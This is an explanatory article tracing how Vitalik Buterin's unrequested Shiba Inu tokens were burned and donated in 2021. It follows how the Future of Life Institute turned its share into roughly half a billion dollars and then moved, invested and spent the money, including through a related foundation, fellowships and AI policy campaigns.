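# Vitalik Buterin's Shiba Inu tokens and the Future of Life Institute's endowment

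## How Buterin received half of all Shiba Inu tokens and gave them away, 2020 to May 2021

In the summer of 2020 the anonymous creators of Shiba Inu, a dog-themed joke cryptocurrency, sent about half of all its tokens to Vitalik Buterin, who had not asked for them. Nine months later those tokens were worth many billions of dollars at market prices. In May 2021 Buterin destroyed about four fifths of them and gave nearly all the rest to an Indian Covid relief fund and to the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit. Both raised far more from their tokens than he had expected, with the institute raising roughly half a billion dollars. In 2026 he publicly criticised the institute's turn towards political campaigning.

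Buterin is a programmer and a co-founder of Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger of accounts and payments that thousands of computers keep in sync, with no company in charge. Its main currency is ether (ETH), but anyone can issue a new token by writing a short program on Ethereum, which is how the Shiba Inu token (SHIB) was created. Each account has a public address, a number to which anyone can send tokens, whether or not the owner wants them. Spending from that address requires a second, secret number called the private key. Burning tokens means sending them to an address from which nobody can retrieve them, which permanently removes them from circulation.

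Most of the large sums in this story are book values, meaning the number of tokens multiplied by the latest market price. At SHIB's highest price of May 2021, Buterin's holding had a book value of about $19 billion, but there were no buyers ready to pay that much. SHIB first traded on Uniswap, an exchange where a program manages pools of paired currencies. The program keeps the product of the two amounts in a pool constant, so a person who sells *s* tokens into a pool of *T* tokens and *E* ether receives *E* × *s* / (*T* + *s*) ether, less a small fee. Selling as many tokens as the pool holds brings in only half of its ether and cuts the price to a quarter. SHIB had little liquidity, meaning that holders could not sell much of it before the price dropped sharply.

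The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. It was small before Buterin's gift, receiving $481,825 in contributions in 2020, according to *Future Of Life Institute*, ProPublica's compilation of its tax returns.

### Why the founder sent half the supply to Buterin

SHIB's founder used the name Ryoshi, and their identity has never been confirmed. In *All Hail The Shiba!*, Ryoshi (2020) presented the coin as an experiment in whether a community could grow with nobody owning or running it. Ryoshi complained that other projects let an insider keep 30% of the tokens in a supposedly locked wallet, which still gave the insider 30% of the say. So the SHIB team would keep no tokens, and Ryoshi would buy any tokens on the market like everybody else.

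A friend whom Ryoshi had met at an Ethereum conference in Osaka wrote the program that created one quadrillion (1,000 trillion) SHIB. The friend put half into a Uniswap pool with 10 ETH and gave the other half to Ryoshi, who had to find a way to get rid of it.

Asked for a roadmap, Ryoshi said the only plan was to burn the rest of the tokens, and pointed to a transfer of more than half the supply to Buterin. Ryoshi said SHIB would grow and survive as long as Buterin did not "rug" them (slang for an insider selling out and leaving the other holders with worthless tokens), and wrote, "There is no greatness without a vulnerable point." The same passage appears in the project's "woofpaper", a joke on the white papers that usually launch a cryptocurrency. The Defiant's *Vitalik Whiplashes Holders of SHIB Meme Coin and Sells Tokens for Charity* quotes it from there.

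The scheme worked only if buyers believed that Buterin would never sell. He was already rich and had no obvious reason to sell a joke coin, so buyers could treat his half as out of circulation and the other half as scarcer. Sending him the tokens also linked the coin to the most famous person in Ethereum. Ryoshi's text does not describe this as an endorsement, but it ends with links to the transfers under the heading "Proof of Vitalik Ownership", which was almost certainly meant as advertising.

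On the Lex Fridman Podcast, in an episode dated 3 June 2021, Buterin called the transfer of SHIB to him a gimmick. He said a project named Tellor had tried a similar one around the end of 2020, when it put about $50,000 of its tokens into his wallet and its supporters then claimed on Twitter that he supported it. He said he publicly sold those tokens as soon as he noticed. He thought the people behind SHIB had been cleverer, because they used an address whose key he kept offline and could not easily reach, though he allowed that they might just have been lucky.

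The day after the May 2021 gifts, Ryoshi gave a loftier account, writing that the transfer had never been a "clean burn" and had given Buterin real power over the coin whether he liked it or not. This was convenient after the fact, but Ryoshi had already named the danger in 2020. Ryoshi also added in 2021 that the claim on the Uniswap pool had gone to Buterin too. In 2020 Ryoshi had said only that the friend threw that claim away so that nobody could ever withdraw the pool, so SHIB's creators seem to have seen sending something to Buterin as nearly the same as throwing it away.

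The tokens reached Buterin's address by 2 August 2020 at the latest. Ryoshi's text is dated that day and links to the individual transactions on Ethereum's public ledger, one for a quarter of the supply and another that Ryoshi labelled as half. Fortune (2021) also places the gift at the coin's launch that August. Some coverage from 2021 gets the date wrong. CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Burns $6B in SHIB Tokens*, from May 2021, says Buterin received half the supply "in recent weeks". In the spring of 2021, the tokens became valuable and people noticed who had them.

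### The days of May 2021

SHIB's price rose because of the success of Dogecoin, the original dog-themed joke currency, whose total market value had climbed to about $50 billion after Elon Musk began to talk about it. Buterin guessed that buyers reasoned that if the leading dog coin was worth $50 billion, the second should be worth $7 billion or $8 billion. SHIB gained nearly 900% in two weeks, large exchanges including Binance began to trade it, and it peaked at $0.00003791 on 10 May.

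By then Buterin had decided that the tokens could do too much good to leave alone. They were in a cold wallet, where the private key never touches a computer with an internet connection. The wallet was on a laptop in Canada, and Covid travel restrictions kept him from going there. As a backup, he had written two numbers on separate sheets of paper, one with him and one in Canada. Adding the numbers gave the key, so a thief who found only one sheet could not have used it. According to *Shiba Inu’s shib created a $1 billion AI war chest*, a CoinDesk article of March 2026, Buterin later said that he called his stepmother, who went to his closet and read out a 78-digit number, and he added it to the one from his backpack.

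He did the sum on a new laptop. His own fortune was now more at risk than the dog tokens, because the same key controlled 325,000 ETH, worth over $1.3 billion at that week's price. Putting the key on an everyday computer would expose all of it. So he spent two days setting up a new wallet that requires several people to approve any payment, checked part of its code himself, and moved the ETH there. He then loaded the old key onto his main computer and started selling.

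Buterin told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had no idea whether the price would collapse after he had sold $1 million or $10 million worth, or whether he could get as much as $200 million out. He sold some of the dog tokens for ETH and gave ETH to several charities. When he could not easily sell more, he donated tokens directly and left the recipients to sell them.

Buterin sent the gifts on 12 May. The largest by far was 50 trillion SHIB, with a book value of about $1.2 billion, to the India Covid Crypto Relief Fund (CryptoRelief). Sandeep Nailwal, co-founder of the blockchain company Polygon, had set up the fund weeks before. India was then recording more than 380,000 Covid cases and 4,000 deaths a day. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*, reported that the fund had until then delivered $1.4 million worth of supplies.

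| Recipient | What it does | What Buterin gave | Approximate value at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoRelief | Covid relief in India | 50 trillion SHIB and 500 ETH | $1.2 billion (book value) |
| Methuselah Foundation | Research against ageing | Mostly other dog-themed tokens | $330 million (book value) |
| GiveWell | Finds and funds cost-effective charities, chiefly in global health | 13,292 ETH | $55 million |
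| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Research on risks from advanced AI | 1,050 ETH | $4,378,159 |
| Charter Cities Institute | Promotes new cities with their own rules | 500 ETH | $2 million |

The exact dollar figure comes from MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*. It implies a price of about $4,170 per ETH, which is the basis for the GiveWell and Charter Cities values in the table. Buterin recalled in 2026 that GiveWell got $50 million, which is close enough to the table's value given that ETH fell by a tenth within a day. The charities could spend the ETH gifts almost at once, but the value of the two largest entries depended on how much the recipients could sell them for.

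SHIB's price dropped 33% on the news, cutting its market value by nearly $4 billion to $7.6 billion. The whole market was weak that week, partly because Musk had announced that Tesla would stop taking Bitcoin, but ETH lost only about 10%. Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, two other dog coins that Buterin had given away, fell 44% and 57%. The dog coins' larger losses suggest that most of SHIB's fall came from the gift itself, or from the discovery that a holder who was expected never to sell had moved his tokens.

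Some holders attacked Buterin on Reddit. Nailwal promised them that the fund would "act responsibly", and a colleague said it was looking for ways to use the tokens without hurting small investors. SHIB's official Twitter account welcomed the gift as a source of legitimacy. Buterin later estimated that for every person who accused him of a rug pull, ten were pleased that their gamble had turned into something useful. That ratio was his impression, and nobody seems to have measured it.

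### The burn, and the tokens he kept back

Late on Sunday 16 May, Buterin burned 410.24 trillion SHIB, with a book value of $6.7 billion. In a note attached to another transaction made at the same time, he said he was burning 90% of his remaining SHIB and would send the other 10% to a charity, not yet chosen, that shared CryptoRelief's aim of preventing large-scale loss of life "but with a more long-term orientation". He also asked the makers of new coins to stop sending them to him and instead give them directly to charities, after talking to those charities, because he did not want to be "a locus of power of that kind".

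Buterin had proposed coins that fund causes in a 2014 article for *Bitcoin Magazine*. *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin says long-awaited shift...* (Lau, 2021) reported a talk in which he described the SHIB gift as a chance to turn the meme bubble into something that did people good. The burn hardly moved the market. CoinDesk recorded a small rise to $0.0000188 and then a fall to around $0.000016.

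The token counts are consistent. Buterin started with about 505 trillion SHIB, slightly over half the supply, as Ryoshi had said. After giving 50 trillion to CryptoRelief, he had about 455 trillion left. He burned 410.24 trillion, or 90% of that, which left about 45 trillion for the charity he had not yet named.

Retellings often get these proportions wrong. Fridman, for instance, introduced the story by saying that Buterin had burned 90% of his tokens and donated 10% to India, but the 90% applied only to what was left after the Indian gift. Buterin burned about 81% of his original holding and set aside 19% for charity. He gave roughly those numbers in the same conversation when he said that he had donated 20% and "dumped" 80%, though "dumped", which usually means sold, can only mean burned here.

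### How the remaining tokens reached FLI

Buterin had also given away the last 45 trillion by the time of the Fridman conversation. He said that one batch had gone to the Indian group and another to a group he would not name because it wanted to make the announcement itself. The announcement came in mid-2021, when the Future of Life Institute launched a $25 million grants programme and credited it to Buterin "and the Shiba Inu community".

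FLI's contributions rose from under half a million dollars in 2020 to $670.5 million in 2021, according to tax returns that ProPublica compiled. A copy of the Wikipedia article *Vitalik Buterin* dates Buterin's gift to May 2021 and values it at $665 million. For about 45 trillion tokens, that is between $0.000014 and $0.000015 each, a little under SHIB's price just after the burn. The transfer therefore most likely took place in the second half of May, since Buterin had still not chosen a recipient when he wrote his note of 16 May. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes the contribution as unconditional and Buterin as the institute's largest donor by far.

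Buterin simplified these events in his March 2026 post, writing that he sold what he could, gave to GiveWell, and split the remaining SHIB in half between CryptoRelief and FLI. The split was nearly even, with 50 trillion tokens going to CryptoRelief and about 45 trillion to FLI. But "the remaining SHIB" has to mean the tokens he gave away, since he had burned more than four times as many. The two transfers were also at least four days apart. He chose CryptoRelief during an emergency and gave to FLI later, after it had, by his account, shown him a plan covering all the major risks it worked on.

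### Whether effective altruists prompted the gifts

Some members of the effective altruism movement, who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, have suggested that they prompted Buterin's donations. In early May 2021, members of Facebook groups for effective altruists who invest in cryptocurrency noticed the size of his holdings and began to discuss how to get him to donate them. Several wrote to him, and some contacted him through people who knew him better. He made his gifts less than two days after the discussions began.

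One of the people involved said they might well have had some influence but could not be sure they deserved credit, and another was unsure how much difference the messages had made. The timing is suggestive but not conclusive. Buterin spent two days preparing the new wallet before he could move anything, so he must have started by about the time the threads appeared. A message could have prompted him only if he acted on it within hours.

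Buterin does not mention any approach in his own accounts. He told Fridman that he saw more and more people discussing the tokens and realised that they were worth billions. In 2024, he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, that he had rushed because of the emergency in India and because he feared the coins could lose 90% of their value overnight. He had expected CryptoRelief to get $25 million at most.

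Buterin told 80,000 Hours that in 2021 he "fully identified" as an effective altruist, having picked up the philosophy from blogs and GiveWell's work. Months earlier, he had sold half of his Dogecoin and given the $4.3 million to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. He had also donated more than $1 million to MIRI over the years, though MIRI still called his gift of 12 May a surprise.

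The list of recipients seems to reflect Buterin's own preferences. He described it as a "pretty broad spray", with the largest share going to global public health, and said that effective altruists in Berkeley, who were far more focused on AI, would have chosen differently. Effective altruist thinking still clearly influenced where some of the money went. The messages of early May may have prompted him to give sooner, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

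## How the donated tokens became dollars and an endowment, 2021 to 2025

Buterin expected FLI to get at most $10 million to $25 million for its 45 trillion SHIB. FLI raised about $500 million, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a report on his 2026 criticism. In 2022 FLI lost more than a quarter of its money on investments and gave most of the rest to other organisations. One of these, the Lightcone Foundation, has nearly the same directors as FLI and now pays almost all of FLI's costs.

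### Why Buterin's estimate was so low

A Uniswap pool keeps the product of the amounts of its two tokens constant, so each further token sold into it fetches less than the last. In an invented example, a pool holds SHIB worth $50 million and ETH worth $50 million, and a charity sells it SHIB with a book value of $665 million all at once. Valued at the starting price, the pool's SHIB grows from $50 million to $715 million. To keep the product the same, its ETH must fall to 50 × 50 / 715, or about $3.5 million. The charity gets the other $46.5 million, which is seven cents for each dollar of book value, and the price of SHIB in the pool drops by 99.5%.

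Selling in small lots raises more money only if new buyers arrive between sales or there are buyers elsewhere. If nobody else trades, a hundred small sales take the same $46.5 million out of the pool as one big sale (ignoring fees), and no quantity of tokens could extract more than the $50 million it held. In May 2021 there were some buyers elsewhere, because Binance and other large exchanges had just begun to trade SHIB.

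An estimate of $10 million to $25 million was sensible for somebody who expected the craze to end within days. Buterin feared that it would, and he had struggled to sell dog coins himself. But he underestimated how many people would still want SHIB after he gave it away.

### How much FLI raised

Several figures for the gift are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Amount | What it measures |
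|---|---|
| $670.5 million | All contributions to FLI in 2021, including cash |
| $665.9 million | Non-cash gifts, at their value when FLI received them |
| $542 million | Proceeds of the SHIB sale, if it caused FLI's whole loss on asset sales that year |
| $537.1 million | FLI's net assets at the end of 2021 |
| About $500 million | Buterin's figure for the cash that FLI raised |

FLI received $665,882,523 in non-cash gifts in 2021, according to the copy of its Form 990 (the yearly return that US charities file with the tax authority) on Intellispect, a site that republishes such returns. Nearly all of it must have been Buterin's SHIB. FLI records gifts at "fair value", which for an asset that trades on an open market generally means its book value, with no discount for a holding too large to sell. FLI could therefore have reported the $665.9 million without selling any of the tokens.

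FLI also reported a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021. If the whole loss was on SHIB, the tokens brought in about $542 million, or 81 cents for each dollar of book value. That is plausible, since FLI had only $2.4 million in assets before the gift. But the loss is a net figure with no breakdown by asset. FLI may have put some of the proceeds into other assets and sold those at a loss, in which case the SHIB brought in more than $542 million.

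FLI's sales may also have raised less. At the end of 2021, FLI held $123.9 million in "other assets", where charities often report cryptocurrency. If all of this was unsold SHIB, still recorded at its value on the day of the gift, FLI's sales had raised only about $418 million by then. Buterin's figure of about $500 million lies between the two estimates.

The $500 million is FLI's total alone and excludes whatever CryptoRelief raised. Some accounts treat it as the combined total for both, but FLI's balance sheet shows that it started 2021 with $2.4 million, spent $16.1 million during the year and still finished with $537.1 million.

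FLI gives no dates, exchanges or brokers for the sale in its reported figures for 2021 or on its finances page. SHIB rose about tenfold in October 2021 and ended the year at roughly twice its price at the time of the gift. Anyone who waited until mid-October to sell would have made a profit on the gift's recorded value. FLI reported a large loss, so it probably sold much of its holding before then.

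We can only guess how FLI sold the tokens. A single sale into one Uniswap pool could have raised $542 million only if the pool had held about $2.9 billion of each of its two tokens, so FLI almost certainly sold in stages. It may have used the large exchanges, or a trading firm that finds buyers privately, as big holders of cryptocurrency often do.

### Where the money went in 2022

The Future of Life Institute began 2022 with $537.1 million and ended it with $11.6 million. The table is based on its *Statements of Financial Position*, which it filed with the German parliament's register of lobbyists.

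| 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net assets on 1 January | $537,063,467 |
| Donations | + $21,898 |
| Dividends and interest | + $4,357,514 |
| Losses on investments | − $150,826,323 |
| Grants to charitable organisations | − $372,709,520 |
| FLI's own programmes | − $5,143,597 |
| Management and general costs | − $1,185,936 |
| Net assets on 31 December | $11,577,503 |

FLI's investment losses equaled 28% of what it had at the start of the year. It lost $90.0 million of this on asset sales, according to ProPublica's compilation of its tax return. The other $60.8 million came from a fall in the value of assets it had not sold. Since FLI had only $11.4 million in investments left by December, it must have given most of those assets away after their value fell.

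It is less clear what FLI had invested in. At the end of 2021 it held $78.0 million in cash, $335.0 million in securities that were not publicly traded (a class that includes stakes in private funds), and the unexplained "other assets". US shares fell by a little under a fifth in 2022 and Bitcoin by nearly two thirds. FLI's 28% loss that year, when it also gave away most of its money, suggests that some of its portfolio was riskier than an ordinary share fund.

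Two related organisations received about half of the $372.7 million. Kindora, a database of charitable grants, lists $162,587,667 from FLI "to establish the Lightcone Foundation" and $25,025,000 to establish and fund the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora wrongly dates both grants to 2025. Both recipients began in 2022 and reported receiving exactly those sums that year, in tax returns republished by Siviq, another charity data site.

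FLI made five grants to US organisations in 2022, by the count of Grantable, a similar database. Matching Kindora's list against the yearly totals gives the other three:

- $2,950,000 to the Improve the News Foundation
- $1,113,685 to the Biocomplexity Survival Alliance, a conservation group
- $161,865 to the Good Ventures Foundation, for fellowships in machine learning

All five add up to $191.8 million. That leaves $180.9 million, nearly half of everything FLI gave away that year, with no named recipient.

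The most likely explanation is a recipient outside the United States. US charities name their domestic grantees on one schedule of the return and report foreign grants on another, which gives regions and amounts but no names. FLI's return for 2024, for example, lists $665,111 in grants to sub-Saharan Africa without naming a recipient. Small foreign grants and awards to individuals could explain a little of the missing sum, but hardly $180.9 million. Without the recipient's name, nobody outside FLI can tell whether that money has been spent or is still invested.

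Some reports also say that the money went into a donor-advised fund, which is true of only a small part of it. Such a fund is a charitable account whose sponsor legally owns the money while the giver recommends grants from it. In 2022, Lightcone paid $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large sponsor of these funds. In its return, Lightcone described setting up a donor-advised fund there and said that it "closely advises and monitors" how the money is distributed. FLI had paid the same sponsor $10 million in 2021 for "charitable work in support of FLI's mission". Lightcone used almost the same wording a year later, so FLI's payment probably went into a donor-advised fund too. Lightcone has since paid the sponsor another $10.75 million. Even if every payment went into such a fund, the total would be about $31 million.

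### The Lightcone Foundation and its directors

The Lightcone Foundation is a grantmaking charity registered in Nevada, with no employees in 2022. Four people governed it that year:

- Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and FLI's president, was its president.
- Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and FLI's executive director, was its secretary.
- Meia Chita-Tegmark, who is married to Tegmark, was its treasurer.
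- Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was a director.

All four also sat on FLI's board, whose only other member was Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI safety researcher. The same four ran the Future of Life Foundation. FLI's directors had thus moved at least $187.6 million to new bodies that they controlled. This was legal, and FLI and Lightcone disclosed in their returns that they were related organisations. Lightcone counted one of the four as independent, while the Future of Life Foundation counted all four, according to Siviq's copy of its return.

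Lightcone received $112.6 million of its starting money as publicly traded securities, which FLI handed over without selling. It then gave $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and lost $5.6 million on investments it still held. At the end of 2022 it had $147.7 million:

- $129.5 million in publicly traded securities
- $11.6 million in stakes in private companies
- $6.5 million in hedge funds
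- a small remainder, mostly unspecified

The Future of Life Foundation is smaller, and its purpose is to develop and support new institutions. It spent nothing in 2022 and finished the year with its $25.0 million intact. Legally, though, it is at the centre of the group. Lightcone is a "supporting organisation" of the foundation, meaning a charity that exists to further the work of another named charity and shares its leadership. FLI, which created the foundation in 2022, was also one of its supporting organisations by 2024, according to the copy of FLI's return on Siviq.

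FLI's accounts do not explain this arrangement, but US tax law may explain why it was used. A charity that gets most of its money from one person risks being classed as a "private foundation", which has to pay out about 5% of its assets each year and pay tax on its investment income. Charities usually avoid this by showing that they have broad public support, which would have been hard for FLI after 2021. A supporting organisation does not have to show public support itself. The charity it supports does, but a new charity like the Future of Life Foundation has five years before it must.

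### How the money came back to FLI

After the 2022 transfers, FLI had enough money left to cover less than a year of spending. It used most of that in 2023 and then came to depend on Lightcone.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received from Lightcone | $4.25 million | $21.05 million | $45.20 million |
| Received from all other donors | $625,000 | $87,000 | $37,000 |
| FLI's spending | $16.3 million | $17.4 million | $46.2 million |
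| FLI's net assets at year end | $1.2 million | $5.1 million | $4.3 million |

The payments in 2023 and 2024 came as investments rather than cash. Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for those years do not name the donor, but FLI's 2024 return attributes the $21.05 million to a related organisation, and Kindora lists grants of $21,050,000 and $4,250,000 from Lightcone to FLI. FLI also gave Lightcone a further $6.5 million, apparently in 2023, which would mean it gave Lightcone more that year than it received.

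FLI named the giver in its *Financial Statements* for 2025, which the auditors signed in June 2026. The statements list $45,197,838 in grants from Lightcone and note that one donor provided 99% of FLI's revenue. FLI's entry in the German lobby register, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists the same payment as an unrestricted donation of about €38.5 million.

FLI writes on its website that it "engaged in limited fundraising in 2025" and covered the gap between income and spending from "our funds functioning as an endowment". But the audited accounts show hardly any gap: FLI took in $45.4 million and spent $46.2 million. The two descriptions are consistent only if "income" on the website means money from outside donors and the "endowment" is Lightcone.

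The 2024 figures support that reading. On an earlier version of the page, the Future of Life Institute reported $85,000 in income from individual and new donors in 2024 and said the rest had come "out of our endowment". Excluding the $21.05 million from Lightcone, it received $86,620 in contributions that year.

Strictly, an endowment is money given on condition that the charity keeps it invested. Buterin's gift carried no such condition, and FLI answered "no" in its 2024 return when asked whether it held any endowments, including those set up by its own board. Accountants use "funds functioning as an endowment" for money that a board has decided to invest for the long term, a decision it can change at any time. FLI used "endowment" on the earlier page and the more accurate phrase on the later one, though even that phrase doesn't indicate that the funds belong to a separate charity.

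Lightcone's total assets were about $174.4 million on the latest return that Kindora covers, apparently the one for 2024. That was more than it had in 2022, even though it had given away about $46 million in between, so its investments must have done well or it must have received other gifts. The $45.2 million it paid FLI in 2025 was about 26% of the $174.4 million. Universities and foundations that want an endowment to last forever usually spend 4% or 5% a year. If Lightcone paid FLI the 2025 amount every year and had no investment gains, its assets would last just under four years. The missing $180.9 million would double that if it is still held by someone friendly to FLI.

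FLI itself keeps very little. Its net assets at the end of 2025 would have paid for about five weeks of that year's spending.

### What happened to CryptoRelief's share

CryptoRelief had slightly more SHIB to sell than FLI did, and it also raised far more than the $25 million Buterin had thought possible. It was slow to spend the money. In January 2022, eight months after the gift and long after the wave of infections that had prompted it, CryptoRelief agreed to send $100 million back to Buterin for Covid research and relief in other countries. He set up a fund called Balvi to give the money out with help from scientific advisers.

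The returned $100 million alone was four times what Buterin had expected the whole gift to raise, and it gave him a direct say over part of a donation he had already made. He has no such say over the money he gave to the Future of Life Institute, which says he has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions.

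## What the Future of Life Institute did with the money, 2021 to 2026

FLI spent an average of about $2.1 million a year from 2015 to 2019, according to the tax returns on ProPublica. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, about 22 times as much. That is nearly a hundred times the $468,809 it spent in 2020, the last year before Buterin's gift, but this comparison exaggerates the growth because FLI spent unusually little in 2020. The grant totals for 2023 and 2024 in the table come from the institute's *2024 FLI Audited Financials*.

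| Year | FLI's spending | Largest items |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.47 million | No salaries |
| 2021 | $16.1 million | $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation |
| 2022 | $379.0 million | $187.6 million to two related charities |
| 2023 | $16.3 million | $9.2 million in grants |
| 2024 | $17.4 million | $7.3 million in grants |
| 2025 | $46.2 million | $26.7 million in grants |

FLI's annual report for 2022 lists spending of $4.4 million. This excludes grants, but it is still almost $2 million less than the accounts show FLI spent on its own programmes and management.

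Besides the grants, FLI spent $6.5 million in 2025 on contractors, lawyers and other professional fees, $5.8 million on media and outreach, and $5.0 million on staff. It spent the remaining $2.2 million on events, travel and offices. Grants made up two thirds of the increase in total spending over 2024. Media spending roughly tripled, from about $1.9 million.

### The $25 million programme and the Buterin fellowships

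FLI first used the gift for the $25 million grants programme, which *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) described as running for several years. The sum matched Buterin's highest guess for the whole gift, and FLI may have chosen it before it knew what the tokens would sell for. It came to about 5% of the eventual proceeds.

The programme aimed to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. FLI defined this broadly. It wanted to fund work on keeping powerful AI in line with human interests and work against anything that might wreck cooperation between countries, from nuclear war and engineered pandemics to "media-bias-fueled hyper-nationalism". This last concern helps to explain why FLI gave $2.95 million in 2022 to the Improve the News Foundation, which Tegmark had started.

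FLI planned to award "Shiba Inu Grants", paid in dollars, to projects and "Vitalik Buterin Fellowships" to people. Its annual reports for 2022 to 2024 do not use the Shiba Inu name or give a running total for the programme. FLI has since given away more than $25 million in a single year, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that counts towards the original promise.

The fellowships lasted longer. Doctoral students get tuition and fees for five years, $40,000 a year to live on at universities in the US, UK and Canada, and $10,000 for research costs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*. Postdoctoral researchers get $80,000 a year and the same $10,000 for research costs, according to the institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*.

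FLI chose eight PhD students and one postdoctoral researcher in 2022, then four people in 2023, four in 2024 and two in 2025, 19 in all. Three people from the 2022 class, Stephen Casper, Xin Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, worked together on a 2023 paper about the flaws of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Another, Zhijing Jin, is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto.

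Five years of stipends for all 15 PhD students would cost $3.0 million. Tuition at expensive US universities could double that. Paying four postdoctoral researchers $80,000 a year for three years, the term FLI planned in 2021, would add just under $1 million. So the fellowships named after Buterin will probably cost less than $10 million, or about 2% of what his tokens raised.

The fellowships also come with an unusual condition. A fellow must agree that, in FLI's assessment, it is "a net negative for humanity" to join a company that is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people) without pushing for strong, binding regulation. Anyone who takes such a job within two years of finishing must give half of their gross pay, including stock options, to a charity. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such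 companies. Many graduates in this field would otherwise join one of them, so the condition may have put off some applicants.

FLI last took applications in November 2025 and January 2026. It then announced that it would accept none in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the programme, and gave no date for resuming.

When FLI announced the first class of fellows, Buterin wrote, "Big thanks to the Shiba Inu community, whose cryptocurrency made these fellowships possible" (quoted in CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Thanks Shiba Inu Community as Grant Program Begins*, 2022). His gift is less directly connected to FLI's other work. FLI draws its operating budget from the endowment, so his money pays for general expenses, including rent and a lobbyist in Brussels.

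### Grants to other organisations

For 2022, FLI highlighted grants of $1 million each to the Foresight Institute, which promotes new technologies, and to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Smaller sums went to two Californian universities. FLI also listed the $1,113,685 for conservation under the name Wise Ancestors, a charity whose board now includes Aguirre.

The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) has a longer list of 16 grants totaling about $8.6 million. Much of this funded technical research. FAR AI, a safety research group, got $1,858,000, and $1,401,000 went to a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent evaluator METR. Separately, FLI promised "millions of dollars" over three years for research on the effects of nuclear war.

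FLI probably did not pay for all of these grants directly. Its accounts show $9.2 million in grants for 2023, but $6.5 million of that apparently went to Lightcone, leaving far too little to cover the other grants listed. The five US recipients FLI reported for 2022 do not include the Foresight Institute or the Californian universities. In both annual reports, FLI calls the sums "recommended", the usual word for grants from a donor-advised fund, so the money may have come from the fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

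The two largest 2024 grants that FLI highlighted were $1.85 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and $1.5 million to the Federation of American Scientists for a study of how AI affects dangers such as nuclear war. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) closed that project with a gala at the International Spy Museum in Washington.

FLI has published much less about the $26.7 million it gave away in 2025. FLI's *2025 Grants* describes eight grants without giving the amounts, and FLI made many others through open competitions. Most of the eight were meant to reach the public or particular communities. They include a faith-based project in Utah, a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project at an institute that studies marriage and child-rearing, and online videos by HITRECORD, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's production company. None of the eight went to a technical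 safety laboratory like those that dominated the 2023 list, although the competitions may have funded some.

### From volunteers to policy staff

Tegmark and Aguirre wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* that in 2021 FLI had begun to change from a "largely volunteer-run organization with a bare handful of staff" into an international one. On its tax returns, FLI reported no salaries up to 2020, and payments of $466,421 to Tegmark and $391,144 to Aguirre in 2022. It listed 19 staff in its 2022 report and had more than 35 by early 2026, with offices in California, Washington, London and Brussels.

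FLI's work in Brussels focused on the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. In August 2021 FLI asked the European Commission to cover general-purpose AI, models such as GPT-3 that can do many kinds of tasks. Slovenia, which then held the EU's rotating presidency, proposed leaving such models out. In May 2022 France, which held the presidency next, proposed duties for their developers. The final law included a version of those duties and took effect in August 2024.

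FLI calls its part in this "instrumental". The order of events is consistent with that claim, and FLI lobbied early, but other groups lobbied for the same thing. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would also have made general-purpose models hard for legislators to ignore. The work was cheap, as FLI spent about $440,000 on staff for EU advocacy in 2022, 10% of the $4.4 million it reported for that year.

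In 2024 FLI campaigned for SB 1047, a California bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, but the governor vetoed it. That year FLI also published the first edition of its AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts graded six AI companies on their safety practices, according to FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026). FLI has not published the cost of either project.

### Public campaigns

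FLI became widely known in March 2023, when it published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 33,000 people signed. FLI credits the letter with starting a worldwide conversation, while The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. Both claims are probably right, since the letter got enormous publicity but no major laboratory paused.

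No source links the letter specifically to Buterin's gift, but what remained of the gift, supplemented by money from Lightcone, covered FLI's budget that year.

On 22 October 2025 FLI went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that can outsmart people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 initial signatories, including Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The total later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. FLI gave no cost for this campaign either, and the endowment's role was again to cover the general budget.

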